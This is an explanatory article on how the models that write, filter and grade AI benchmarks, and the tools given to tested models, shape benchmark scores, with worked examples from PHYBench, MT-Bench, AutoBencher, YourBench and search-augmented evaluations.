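# How the abilities of question-writing and grading models affect AI benchmark scores

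## How a model that writes or grades a test affects the scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare the abilities of AI models. People used to write the questions, and simple programs checked the answers. Language models now do much of both jobs. An evaluator model is any model that helps build or score a benchmark, and the tested model is the one whose ability the benchmark should measure. The tested model's score can therefore depend on the evaluator model's knowledge, reasoning and tools.

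### One question, from writing to grading

PHYBench, a set of physics problems up to Olympiad difficulty, includes a question about four identical balls, each of weight P. Three touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres, and the fourth rests on top. The solver must find the tension in the rope.

Physics students proposed the PHYBench questions. On other benchmarks, a language model writes the questions, sometimes with access to a document or a search engine. Both kinds of benchmark need a stored reference answer, which is (√6/18)P in the PHYBench example. A model that writes a question usually writes its reference answer too. Sometimes the question writer supplies a program that computes the answers, and one error in the program can affect many of them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which models apply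 written rules to cases, reports that restoring one missing limit in such a program changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

A model can also filter the questions once they are written. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had a model score several systems' answers to each candidate question and kept the questions on which those scores differed most. In a small pilot with 15 systems, the variance in scores that came from real differences between systems rose from 0.0027 to 0.6958, though the pilot's two arms also had different numbers of questions. The drawback of such a filter is that it tends to remove questions on which the filtering model cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

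The tested model then answers inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered the question about the balls with P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives (√6/18)P, the reference answer. But PHYBench's grader is a program that compares the written form of two expressions, and it scored the answer zero. A language model grader might or might not recognise that the two forms are equal, depending on how well it does algebra.

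In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), by Ansari, Sun and colleagues, physicists re-examined apparent model failures on six physics benchmarks. They traced 194 of 308 errors to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the tested model. For four of the six benchmarks, they examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so the proportions describe the errors that remain when a very strong model takes the test. A weaker model would have made more errors of its own. The questions came from exercises, examinations and human experts, so bad answer keys are not limited to tests written by models.

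### How models came to grade and write tests

Model grading spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 hand-written, two-turn questions. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it with every sentence starting with A. Responses to a task like that can't be checked against a stored answer, so the researchers used GPT-4 as the grader. It either picked the better of two answers (pairwise grading) or scored a single answer, and the researchers added a reference answer to the prompt where one made sense. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human labellers, mostly graduate students, on 85% of votes, while the labellers agreed with one another on 81%. These findings are dated because the graded answers came from models such as LLaMA-13B. They also measure agreement with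 human preference, which can differ from correctness.

Model-written tests followed, including those of AutoBencher, in which a model with tools writes questions for models without them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 31.2% used at least some model-generated questions. Models did part of the scoring on 17.1% of the benchmarks and all of it on 3.1%, while 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call model grading the dominant way to evaluate language models. That description is not a count, though it may well be true by now.

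### Gaps in ability, tools and information

How accurately a model grades depends on its prompt as well as its ability. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve elementary problems of the kind it misgraded when asked separately. The wrong answers had misled it. Failures fell to 6 of 20 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 of 20 when it wrote its own solution in a separate step and was then shown that solution as a reference answer.

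It helps to distinguish three kinds of gap between an evaluator model and a tested model. An ability gap is a difference in what the two can do unaided. A tool gap exists when only one of them has search or code execution. An information gap exists when one has a document, a computed result or a reference answer that the other cannot see. If the question writer has this extra material, it is called privileged information. The gaps can offset each other. For example, a weaker grader with a correct reference answer may grade more accurately than a stronger one without it.

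Tested models can also differ in their access to tools. In the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had tools on the three expert-written benchmarks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had none on any benchmark. After the auditors' corrections, Gemini scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher than Fable 5 on each of the three benchmarks where no model had tools, and 7 to 24 points lower on each of the three expert-written ones. The two groups of benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so tools may explain only part of the reversal. Still, the scores on the expert-written benchmarks are not a reliable comparison of the models themselves.

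A tool gap can suit a benchmark's purpose. A benchmark builder who wants to measure what a model remembers will let the question writer search, so that the reference answers are right, and make the tested model work closed-book, without any outside source. Letting each model use its own maker's tools is just as reasonable for somebody who wants to compare products. The gap becomes a fault when people read the score as a measure of something else, for instance when they take a closed-book score to show what the model could do with a search engine.

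### The score that an imperfect grader gives

The effect of a grader's errors on a score is easy to work out when the grader only passes or fails each answer. Let a be the tested model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are really right. The grader's true positive rate t is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its false positive rate f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of N answers, aN are right, and the grader passes t of those. The other (1 − a)N are wrong, and it passes f of those. Add the two groups, divide by N, and the observed score S is

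S = ta + f(1 − a) = f + (t − f)a.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation in slightly different notation. The correction it builds on this relation goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. A model that is always wrong scores f, a model that is always right scores t, and between these points the score changes linearly with accuracy. Scores are therefore too high for models whose accuracy is below a = f/(f + 1 − t) and too low for models above it. In the paper's example, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, which puts this threshold at an accuracy of 0.75.

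The numbers in this table are invented, to show what the formula does to a comparison of two models.

| | True accuracy a | t | f | Observed score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates, model A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.865 |
| Same error rates, model B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.8225 |
| Different error rates, model A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.815 |
| Different error rates, model B | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.8405 |

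In the top two rows, the grader has the same error rates on both models. The formula multiplies every gap by t − f, so the true gap of 0.05 shrinks to 0.0425, but A stays ahead, as it will for any grader with t greater than f. This is why Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing graders by t − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, rather than by accuracy. A smaller gap also takes more questions to detect. If the two models answer separate random samples of questions, a benchmark needs about two-thirds more questions to tell 0.865 from 0.8225 than to tell 0.90 from 0.85 with the same confidence.

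In the bottom two rows, the grader recognises 98% of B's right answers but only 90% of A's, so B scores higher although A is the better model. With A's figures unchanged, any t above 0.95 for B reverses the order. The grader could miss more of A's right answers because A words them in a way it doesn't recognise, or because A solves problems that are too hard for the grader. The second possibility is the concern about Omni-MATH-2, a mathematics benchmark whose grader was weaker than the models it marked.

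Such reversals also happen with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two small models' answers to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with a known answer key. According to the key, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 0.766 and Qwen 2.5 7B's was 0.718. Mistral Large's grades put Gemma at 0.699 and Qwen at 0.826. On the separate third of the questions that Fiedler used to estimate its error rates, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It was also a poor grader overall, and accepted more than 60% of each model's wrong answers.

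The grader in this experiment did not see the final answer letter that the key scores, which affects how far the result generalises. Fiedler removed the letter and asked the grader whether the reasoning alone was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. If a model picked the right letter after muddled reasoning, the key would mark it correct, but the grader could rightly fail it. Some of the 24-point difference in t may therefore be a real difference in how well the two models explain themselves. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, so the result does not depend on a quirk of Mistral Large. On the maths questions, where the two models were nearly level at 0.738 and 0.735, both graders put Qwen ahead by about four points.

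### Wrong reference answers

The analysis above assumes that an answer counted as right is factually correct. If the reference answer is wrong, even a flawless grader that compares answers with it will fail a correct response. With such a grader, a model that is right on every question scores 1 − w, where w is the share of reference answers that are wrong. An imperfect grader adds its own errors. With w = 0.05 and the grader from the top of the table, the same model scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075. The first term covers questions with correct reference answers. The second covers questions with wrong ones, where the model's correct answer passes only if the grader makes a mistake.

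In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. On most of the benchmarks they examined, faulty labels caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. They also found real failures mixed in with these, so the last few points on an old benchmark are not always noise.

Flawed questions and reference answers can distort scores far more on hard benchmarks. After Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 of the 50 condensed matter theory problems in CMT-Benchmark and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The grader stayed the same, so the rise came from the changes to the questions and reference answers. Repair involves judgement, and filling in a missing assumption may make a question a little easier than its author intended, but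 the team tried to add only what a unique answer required.

Wrong reference answers limit the score a fully correct model can get, but they can also change how models rank, because a model can agree with a wrong answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) warns that a model may match detected labelling errors because it has seen the labels or because it shares the rule of thumb that produced them. In an invented benchmark, 5% of the reference answers are wrong. Model A answers 97% of both the sound and the faulty questions correctly, and scores 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215. Model B answers only 93% of the sound questions correctly but reproduces every wrong reference answer, so it scores 0.8835 + 0.05 = 0.9335. When a language model writes the questions, closely related models are the obvious candidates to repeat its errors as B does.

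### Random and systematic error

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the random error in a score, but not the bias caused by the grader. Chance partly determines which questions are selected and which answers the grader misjudges, and these effects average out over many questions. The shares of correct answers (t) and wrong answers (f) that the grader marks as correct are properties of the grader, so adding questions doesn't change them. Suppose that the grader with t = 0.95 and f = 0.10 marks a model whose true accuracy is 0.90. On 100 questions, the expected score is 0.865, which is 0.035 too low, with a standard error of about 0.034. On 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.0034, but the expected score is still 0.865.

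Repeating the grading doesn't expose the problem either. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders. Two of the graders, both in commercial use, gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts that depended heavily on the order in which the answers appeared. A ranking can also look reliable when the verdicts behind it are hard to explain. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a model-graded benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four graders scored each answer on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. On average, a grader's scores on the criteria left about 55% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. Yet the ranking was almost perfectly stable once the verdicts were converted into Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess. Some of that 55% may reflect good reasons that the rubric leaves out, but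 the ranking doesn't show how much is error.

Anand put a number on what extra questions can do. The analysis splits the variation in scores into parts and looks at the one that arises when a grader favours particular systems over others. More questions shrink the other sources of error towards zero. This part shrinks only with more graders. With a single grader, reliability, the share of variation in the final scores that reflects real differences between systems, can never exceed

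V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × grader)),

where V(system) is the variance between systems and V(system × grader) is the variance from graders' differing treatment of them. For MT-Bench questions under a common 0–5 marking scheme the limit came to 0.60 with a panel of nine graders, one of them deliberately weak, and to 0.798 with the six current ones. The usual standard is 0.8. The other two public benchmarks in the study cleared it with the six current graders, so the limit always exists but is not always low enough to hurt.

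Pairwise grading raised the limit to 0.986, apparently because graders agree more readily on which of two answers is better than on how many marks each deserves. But it also introduced a systematic error. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators have to run each pair in both orders to cancel the effect. Anand's figures contain no true scores, only agreement and disagreement among graders, so a preference shared by every grader on the panel would look like a real difference between the systems.

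## AutoBencher: questions written with tools that the tested models lack

A language model that writes test questions from memory will get some of the reference answers wrong, and it will struggle to write questions harder than those it can answer itself. *AutoBencher* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by giving the question writer documents and software that the tested models can't use. It also searches for topics on which models do badly. A low score on one of its tests may therefore come from gaps in the tested model's knowledge, its lack of those tools, or the way AutoBencher picked the topic.

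### How the search works

AutoBencher's user names a broad domain, such as history. GPT-4 Turbo, the question writer, proposes five topics, and the system drops any that too few people look up on Wikipedia. GPT-4 then writes 50 questions with reference answers on each remaining topic. One of the tested models, called the candidate, answers them. In the next round, GPT-4 receives the candidate's accuracy on every topic so far and tries to propose harder topics. Eight rounds cover up to 40 topics and 2,000 questions, and cost about $15. For knowledge and mathematics, the candidates were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B.

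The system then compares the topics using the accuracies of 17 models. If a(m) is the accuracy of model m on a topic's questions, the three quantities are:

- Difficulty = 1 − max a(m), the error rate of the best model.
- Separability = the average distance between a(m) and the mean accuracy of all the models.
- Novelty = 1 − r. A linear regression predicts each model's accuracy on the topic from its accuracies on existing benchmarks, and r is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies. If the older benchmarks already predict the order of the models, r is 1 and novelty is 0.

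The winning topic is the one with the highest value of

J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability,

where the constants β₁ and β₂ set the weight of the last two terms. GPT-4 then writes 300 to 500 questions on that topic, and these make up the benchmark.

J does not measure whether the reference answers are correct. If GPT-4 writes many wrong answers on a topic, the topic will look difficult because good models' answers will not match them. It may also look novel if the errors change the models' ranking. Without an outside source of correct answers, the search could therefore end up selecting the topics GPT-4 knows least about.

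### What the question writer has

Li and colleagues supply different privileged information depending on the domain. For history, economics and science, GPT-4 gets Wikipedia articles on the topic and writes questions and answers from them. For mathematics, it writes a Python program along with each question, and the program's output becomes the reference answer. For languages other than English, it writes the question in English and a translation system translates it, so the method is unreliable for languages with little training data, which the system translates less well. The safety tests use no privileged information. GPT-4 writes harmful requests, and the score is the share that a model refuses.

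The researchers give the question-writing model these tools for two reasons. Answers taken from an article or a program are more likely to be right, and the model can write questions that it couldn't answer without the source. The researchers tested the second reason by having it write economics questions without the articles. The best models then got every question right, and the median model scored 95%. When the questions were written with the articles, the best model scored about 68%.

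The AutoBencher paper also compares its system with LM-Examiner, an earlier system whose question writer relies on its own memory. ChatGPT scored over 97% on LM-Examiner's questions and about 60% on AutoBencher's. This is weaker evidence about the effect of tools, because AutoBencher had also searched for hard topics, but it too suggests that questions written with tools are harder.

Li and colleagues suggest that more time to reason could also give the question-writing model an advantage, as could tasks that are easier in one direction than the other. For example, the model can quickly multiply two large primes and then ask for the factors of the product.

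Giving the question writer an article that the tested models can't see suits a closed-book test of memory, but the writer can easily produce questions that are unclear without the article. One published AutoBencher question, on the topic of secret societies, asks who was assassinated in 1963. The reference answer is John F. Kennedy, but Medgar Evers and Ngo Dinh Diem were also assassinated that year, so a model that names either of them has made no factual mistake. GPT-4's instructions did ask for questions that could be answered without the article, but the automatic check only compared the wording of the answers with the article's text, so it could not catch vague questions.

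### Scores on the finished tests

AutoBencher produced about 4,000 questions. The best model's accuracy was reported as 22% lower than on human-made benchmarks, and the ranking correlation as 27% lower. Both figures are differences in points, not relative changes, and they match the averages over history, economics and science, where the human-made questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. In mathematics, difficulty rose from 0.386 to 0.514. For other languages, the published difficulty is 0.113, against 0.606 for the human-made set. That contradicts the researchers' statement that the gains held in every domain, unless the two numbers were swapped. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't cover newer models.

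To find out whether the topics themselves were hard, Li and colleagues had people write new questions on the same topics with Wikipedia open. (The current version of the paper lists crowd workers as the question writers, but an earlier version with the same figures lists one of the researchers.) The table shows difficulty, defined as the best model's error rate.

| | MMLU | AutoBencher | Human questions on AutoBencher's topics |
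|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.103 | 0.440 | 0.269 |
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.321 | 0.130 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.475 | 0.268 |
| Average | 0.186 | 0.412 | 0.222 |

The researchers take these results as evidence that the topics expose real gaps in the models' knowledge. The evidence is fairly good for novelty, since human questions on these topics were 0.16 more novel than MMLU on average, compared with 0.27 for AutoBencher's. It is weak for difficulty, because the human questions raised average difficulty by only 0.036, about a sixth of AutoBencher's increase, and were easier than MMLU in science. Most of the extra difficulty therefore came from GPT-4's questions rather than the topics. Some of those questions ask about obscure details, which is a legitimate way to make a test harder, but others are vague.

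Similarly, Gemini Pro, a Google model, ranked sixth or seventh of the 17 models on the existing benchmarks but fell to 16th in history, 15th in economics and 14th in science on AutoBencher's questions. Li and colleagues present this as a weakness that older tests had missed. On the human questions, it was again 15th in economics, but eighth in history and fifth in science. The weakness in economics therefore looks real, but the falls in history and science probably have more to do with how GPT-4 writes questions.

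### Checks on the answers and the writer

Human checkers judged 92.8% of the answers correct in history, 93.3% in science, 96.7% in economics and 97.0% in mathematics. Crowd workers compared the history, science and economics answers with a paragraph that GPT-4 had picked from the source article, and with the whole article if the paragraph wasn't enough. Doctoral students in computer science checked the mathematics. With 7.2% of the history answers wrong, a model that gave the true answer to every question would score about 93%. The best model scored 53%, so wrong reference answers explain only a small part of the low scores. But the crowd workers were checking whether the article supported the answer, and the Kennedy question would pass that check.

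Li and colleagues also checked whether the question-writing model favoured models from its own family. Claude 3 Opus, made by Anthropic, outscored GPT-4 Turbo on GPT-4's questions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the economics questions instead, the GPT and Claude models kept the same relative order. This makes a large bias unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed because they compared only the order. In science, Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 Turbo by 12 points on MMLU but was level with it on GPT-4's questions. The change from multiple-choice to open questions could explain this, and so could self-bias, since GPT-4 also graded the answers.

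### What a wrong answer in mathematics can mean

One of AutoBencher's mathematics questions is how likely someone is to roll a 1 on an ordinary die and then get tails on a coin flip. A program can calculate this in one line, such as `print((1/6) * (1/2))`, and the stored answer is 0.08333. GPT-4 had to choose the right operation, but Python did the arithmetic. If GPT-4's program had added the two probabilities instead, Python would have returned 0.66667, and the benchmark would have stored that wrong answer.

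The tested models had no Python, and the researchers did not prompt them to reason step by step. A model that answers 0.667 has probably added where it should have multiplied, a mistake that a calculator wouldn't have prevented. A model that answers 0.0667 may have set the problem up correctly but made an error in the division. An answer of 1/12 is correct, and the grader has to recognise that.

The best model got slightly under half of the mathematics questions right. That score is surprisingly low if the published examples are typical, since another asks for 72 + 18 − (6 × 5). Models of that generation could do such sums when they wrote out the steps, so the instructions may have lowered their scores more than the lack of Python did.

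Testing the model twice more on the same questions would distinguish between most of the explanations. In the first run, the model would write out its working without using code. In the second, it would write a program and a computer would run it.

| Cause of the original failure | Written working, no code | Model's program, run by a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | Usually fails | Usually fails |
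| Slip in arithmetic | Often passes | Passes |
| Calculation too long to do by hand | Fails | Passes |
| Wrong reference answer | Fails | Fails |

A wrong method and a wrong reference answer produce the same pattern, so a person has to read those cases. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, the tester should recheck the reference answer. The tester should also repeat the original closed-book run, because models don't always give the same answer twice and some failures will turn into passes without any help.

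For knowledge questions, the equivalent run gives the tested model the article. If the model then answers correctly, it didn't know the fact before. If it still fails, either it misread the article or the question is bad.

### Choosing questions that a model fails

AutoBencher's search creates a second problem, which would exist even if every model had the same tools. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Both fail the same 20 questions, and each fails another 10 that the other gets right. A benchmark builder who wants a harder test keeps only the 30 questions the first model fails. The first model now scores zero and the second scores 33%, although the two are equally good.

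AutoBencher has a milder version of this problem. It picks topics rather than single questions, then writes new questions on them, so a candidate's real weaknesses carry over but its bad luck on particular questions doesn't. In the safety tests, five models served as candidates and five did not. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused on AutoBencher and on HarmBench, an existing set of such requests.

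| | Candidate in the search | HarmBench | AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Yes | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 0.63 | 0.69 |
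| Mistral 7B | No | 0.23 | 0.31 |

All five candidates refused less often on AutoBencher than on HarmBench, while four of the five other models refused more often. The exception was GPT-4o, which is closely related to the candidate GPT-4o mini. As a result, Llama 3 70B appears safer than GPT-4 Turbo on AutoBencher but much less safe on HarmBench. Li and colleagues suggest that the Llama models did well because the search had not targeted their weaknesses. Ten models and two quite different tests are too little evidence to establish the size of the effect, but these figures are unsuitable for ranking the Llama models against the candidates.

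The knowledge tests don't show the same pattern. Mixtral lost places in history and economics, but GPT-3.5 Turbo never fell below its usual rank, and Mistral 7B moved by at most three places in either direction. The final comparison across all 17 models may have reduced the candidates' influence on these tests.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used a method called AFLite to filter four language-understanding datasets with each of 18 models. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. Stronger filtering models left harder questions. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before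 filtering, and no model scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed depending on which model was used to filter the questions. The model used as the filter nearly always fell in the ranking and never rose. These were small models trained for each task, so the size of the effect may be different for current models.

The questions that survived were also the ones on which human labellers had disagreed most. Some of these are hard, and others are ambiguous or mislabelled. Keeping only the questions that a model fails can therefore increase the share of wrong reference answers. For example, if 5% of the reference answers in a set are wrong, a filtering model might answer 90% of the sound questions correctly and never match a wrong reference answer. It would then fail 9.5% of the set through its own mistakes and 5%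 because the reference answers are wrong, so about a third of the new benchmark would have wrong reference answers. Anyone who filters for difficulty should check the answers again afterwards.

The results of filtering also depend on the filtering model's ability. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges to remove those that a model can answer from the four options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options eight times in random orders, and Ovcharov dropped the items on which it picked the right option at least five times. Haiku chose correctly on 20.4% of the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the filtering, chose correctly on 51.5%.

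Haiku did the filtering, which lowered its own score, as filtering usually does for the model that does it. GPT-5.6's score shows that a weaker model can't remove clues it doesn't notice. Most of the other models that Ovcharov tested gained little from the options after correction for their preference for particular positions, so the problem mainly affects comparisons involving the strongest models.

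Benchmark builders still select tasks that models do badly on. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 tasks, but leading models scored too high on them to be told apart. It therefore averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept the ten groups of tasks with the lowest averages. Using models from three companies is fairer than using one, and selecting whole groups reduces the effect of luck on single tasks. A model from a fourth company would still have an advantage over those three, because no tasks were removed for being easy for it.

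Selecting questions can also favour a model. For *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved, to check that the reference answers were right. GPT-5 would therefore score close to 100% on these problems. The researchers expect a bias towards the model families they used and intend the problems for training, not for benchmarks.

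*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, has a similar filter. It keeps harmful questions that models from at least two of five families refuse, which could make those families look safer. *JMedEthicBench* checks for this by comparing 15 models from the filtering families with three from other families. This is the right comparison, but three models is a small sample.

### Later question generators

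Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ARENABENCHER*, try to avoid the bias by using many models to select questions. Their system rewrites the questions of an existing benchmark, and a second model checks that each new version has a correct answer and still tests the same skill. The system then draws a random sample from the pool of models under test, about the square root of the pool's size, and keeps the versions on which the sample does worst on average. It uses each model about equally often over the whole benchmark. This spreads the penalty across the pool, but models outside the pool are still not penalized.

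Liu and colleagues also score the result for fairness, and here the mathematics causes trouble. They define fairness as 1 minus the average distance between each model's number of failures and the mean number, divided by the number of questions. On a test with right and wrong answers, a model's failures divided by the number of questions is 1 minus its accuracy. The average distance is therefore the same as separability, and

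fairness = 1 − separability.

Any change that increases the spread of the models' scores lowers measured fairness by the same amount. A test is fairest by this measure when every model gets the same score, so the measure doesn't distinguish a biased benchmark from one that shows real differences between models.

*YourBench* (2025) is closer to AutoBencher's original idea of giving the writer a source. The user supplies the documents, which can be private or very recent. Several models write questions from them, so the test doesn't depend on one writer's habits. Every answer must cite exact passages from the document, and a program discards questions whose citations don't match the text closely enough. It then merges near-duplicate questions and gives more weight to points that several questions covered. The developers released 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, so that models of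 the time could not have learned the answers in training.

Twenty human annotators judged a sample of about 2,000 questions and found about 85% valid on average. The rate depended on which model wrote the questions and reached 96% for OpenAI's o3 mini, whose questions were also among the least varied. A question was valid if a reader could answer it from the document alone. That standard is right if the tested model also gets the document, but then the question writer no longer has an information advantage. The standard is too weak for a closed-book test, because a question that is clear to someone with the document can be too vague for a model that doesn't have it.

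*YourBench* also recreated seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, and reports that the new questions ranked the models by average score in exactly the same order as the originals. Across the 56 pairs of model and subject, however, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30. A test generated this way may be good enough to rank models by general ability, but it is a poor guide to which model knows more about a particular subject, such as anatomy.

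## The same questions answered with and without tools

AutoBencher's question writer could run Python, but its tested models couldn't. A benchmark builder has to decide which tools the tested models get separately from which tools are used to write the questions, and state that decision. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests from Google that includes tests with and without search. For FACTS Parametric, a test of factual memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro used search to draft the reference answers, but the tested models answer closed-book. For FACTS Search, the question writers also used outside sources, including Wikipedia, and the tested models get a search engine.

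The two tests rank models differently. GPT-4.1 scored higher than Claude 4.5 Opus on Parametric, 51.5% to 30.6%, but lower on Search, 64.6% to 73.2%. The tests use different questions, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't give the benefit of search. Both rankings can be right because the tests measure different abilities.

| Tool policy | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| No tools | What the model knows and can work out unaided |
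| The same tools for every model | How well the model works with those particular tools, plus what it already knows |
| Each maker's own tools | How well the product works |
| Any tools at all | The best result that anyone has so far got out of the model |

Unless a benchmark states whether models could use tools, a reader can't interpret a wrong answer. If a model names last year's chief executive as a company's current one, it has an understandable gap in its knowledge if it worked closed-book, but it failed at something it could have done if it had a search engine.

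### Search is not one condition

When models answer with search, the choice of search tool can matter more than the choice of model. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on TREKBENCH-WILD, a set of 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing datasets. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, without search and with each of four search tools. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

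| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 16.7 | 31.9 |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Tavily | 41.0 | 40.3 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic's search | 43.1 | 47.2 | −4.1 |
| OpenAI's search | 70.1 | 42.4 | 27.7 |

Every search tool helped Qwen. GPT-5.4 gained 21.5 points from OpenAI's search but did worse with each of the other three tools than with no search. With Tavily it got 11 fewer questions right than with no search, and on so small a test, part of that gap could be luck. The 49-question gap between GPT-5.4's best and worst search tools is far too large to be luck.

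In the row for OpenAI's search, the two models worked under slightly different conditions. GPT-5.4 used the tool built into OpenAI's service. Qwen couldn't call that tool directly, so a GPT model ran the searches for it and passed back a list of results. Tavily and DuckDuckGo are open to outside users, so conditions in those rows are closer to equal, and the two models score nearly the same.

In their main comparison, Hu and colleagues let the OpenAI and Anthropic models use their own search tools and gave Tavily to the downloadable ones. They conclude that the downloadable models lag well behind. That fairly describes what users would get, but much of GPT-5.4's 30-point lead over Qwen there depends on the search tool. GPT-5.4 also leads without search, and that lead must come from the model's own knowledge or reasoning.

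GPT-5.4 may have done worse with DuckDuckGo than without search because a poor search can bring up outdated pages that lead the model to abandon correct answers. It had a good chance of knowing many answers already, since its training data runs to the end of August 2025 and most of the questions concern 2025 or earlier. On the 31 questions from InfoDeepSeek, one of the datasets, it got 17 right without search and 5 with DuckDuckGo. Hu and colleagues didn't diagnose the DuckDuckGo failures, but they did examine GPT-5.4's failures with OpenAI's search, by rerunning the model with only the pages that supported the right answer and then with the other search results added back. In 88.9% of the failures they reviewed, the model mishandled the evidence, mostly because conflicting pages distracted it.

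Even the closed-book score depends on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model works before it answers. At high effort, GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search. At lower effort, it scored 22.9% without search and 44.4% with it, so raising the effort improved the score slightly more than adding search did.

A model with a good search tool can also be denied credit for a correct answer because the benchmark's reference answer is out of date. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers behind apparent failures, and 76% of the annotation errors they found were answers that had changed since they were written.

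### How much search adds when the answer is always there

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, controlled the search. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by the maker of any model they tested. In one task, the model had to judge whether a claim such as "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid CF" was true. Each fact supplied a true claim with the current value and a false one with the old value, so a model that guessed would get about half right.

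For 223 of the facts, every model received the same saved list of ten search results and could open the pages. The list always included a page with the right answer. For 62 facts, the researchers inserted that page because the search engine hadn't placed it in its top ten.

Search raised accuracy by between 27.0 points (qwen3-8b, from 58.4% to 85.4%) and 42.1 points (gpt-oss-120b, from 51.0% to 93.1%). These percentages exclude claims that a model marked as unverifiable, which happened much more often without search. Measured by the number of correct verdicts, search helped both models more than the accuracy gains suggest, with gpt-oss-120b rising from 128 to 394 and qwen3-8b from 129 to 303.

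The study and TREKBENCH-WILD measure different things, so the gains of 27 to 42 points don't contradict GPT-5.4's losses with Tavily. Walters and colleagues chose facts that the models were very unlikely to know and made sure the answer was available to them. Their figures show how well models use evidence once a search has found it. On TREKBENCH-WILD, a model might already know the answer, and the search might not find it.

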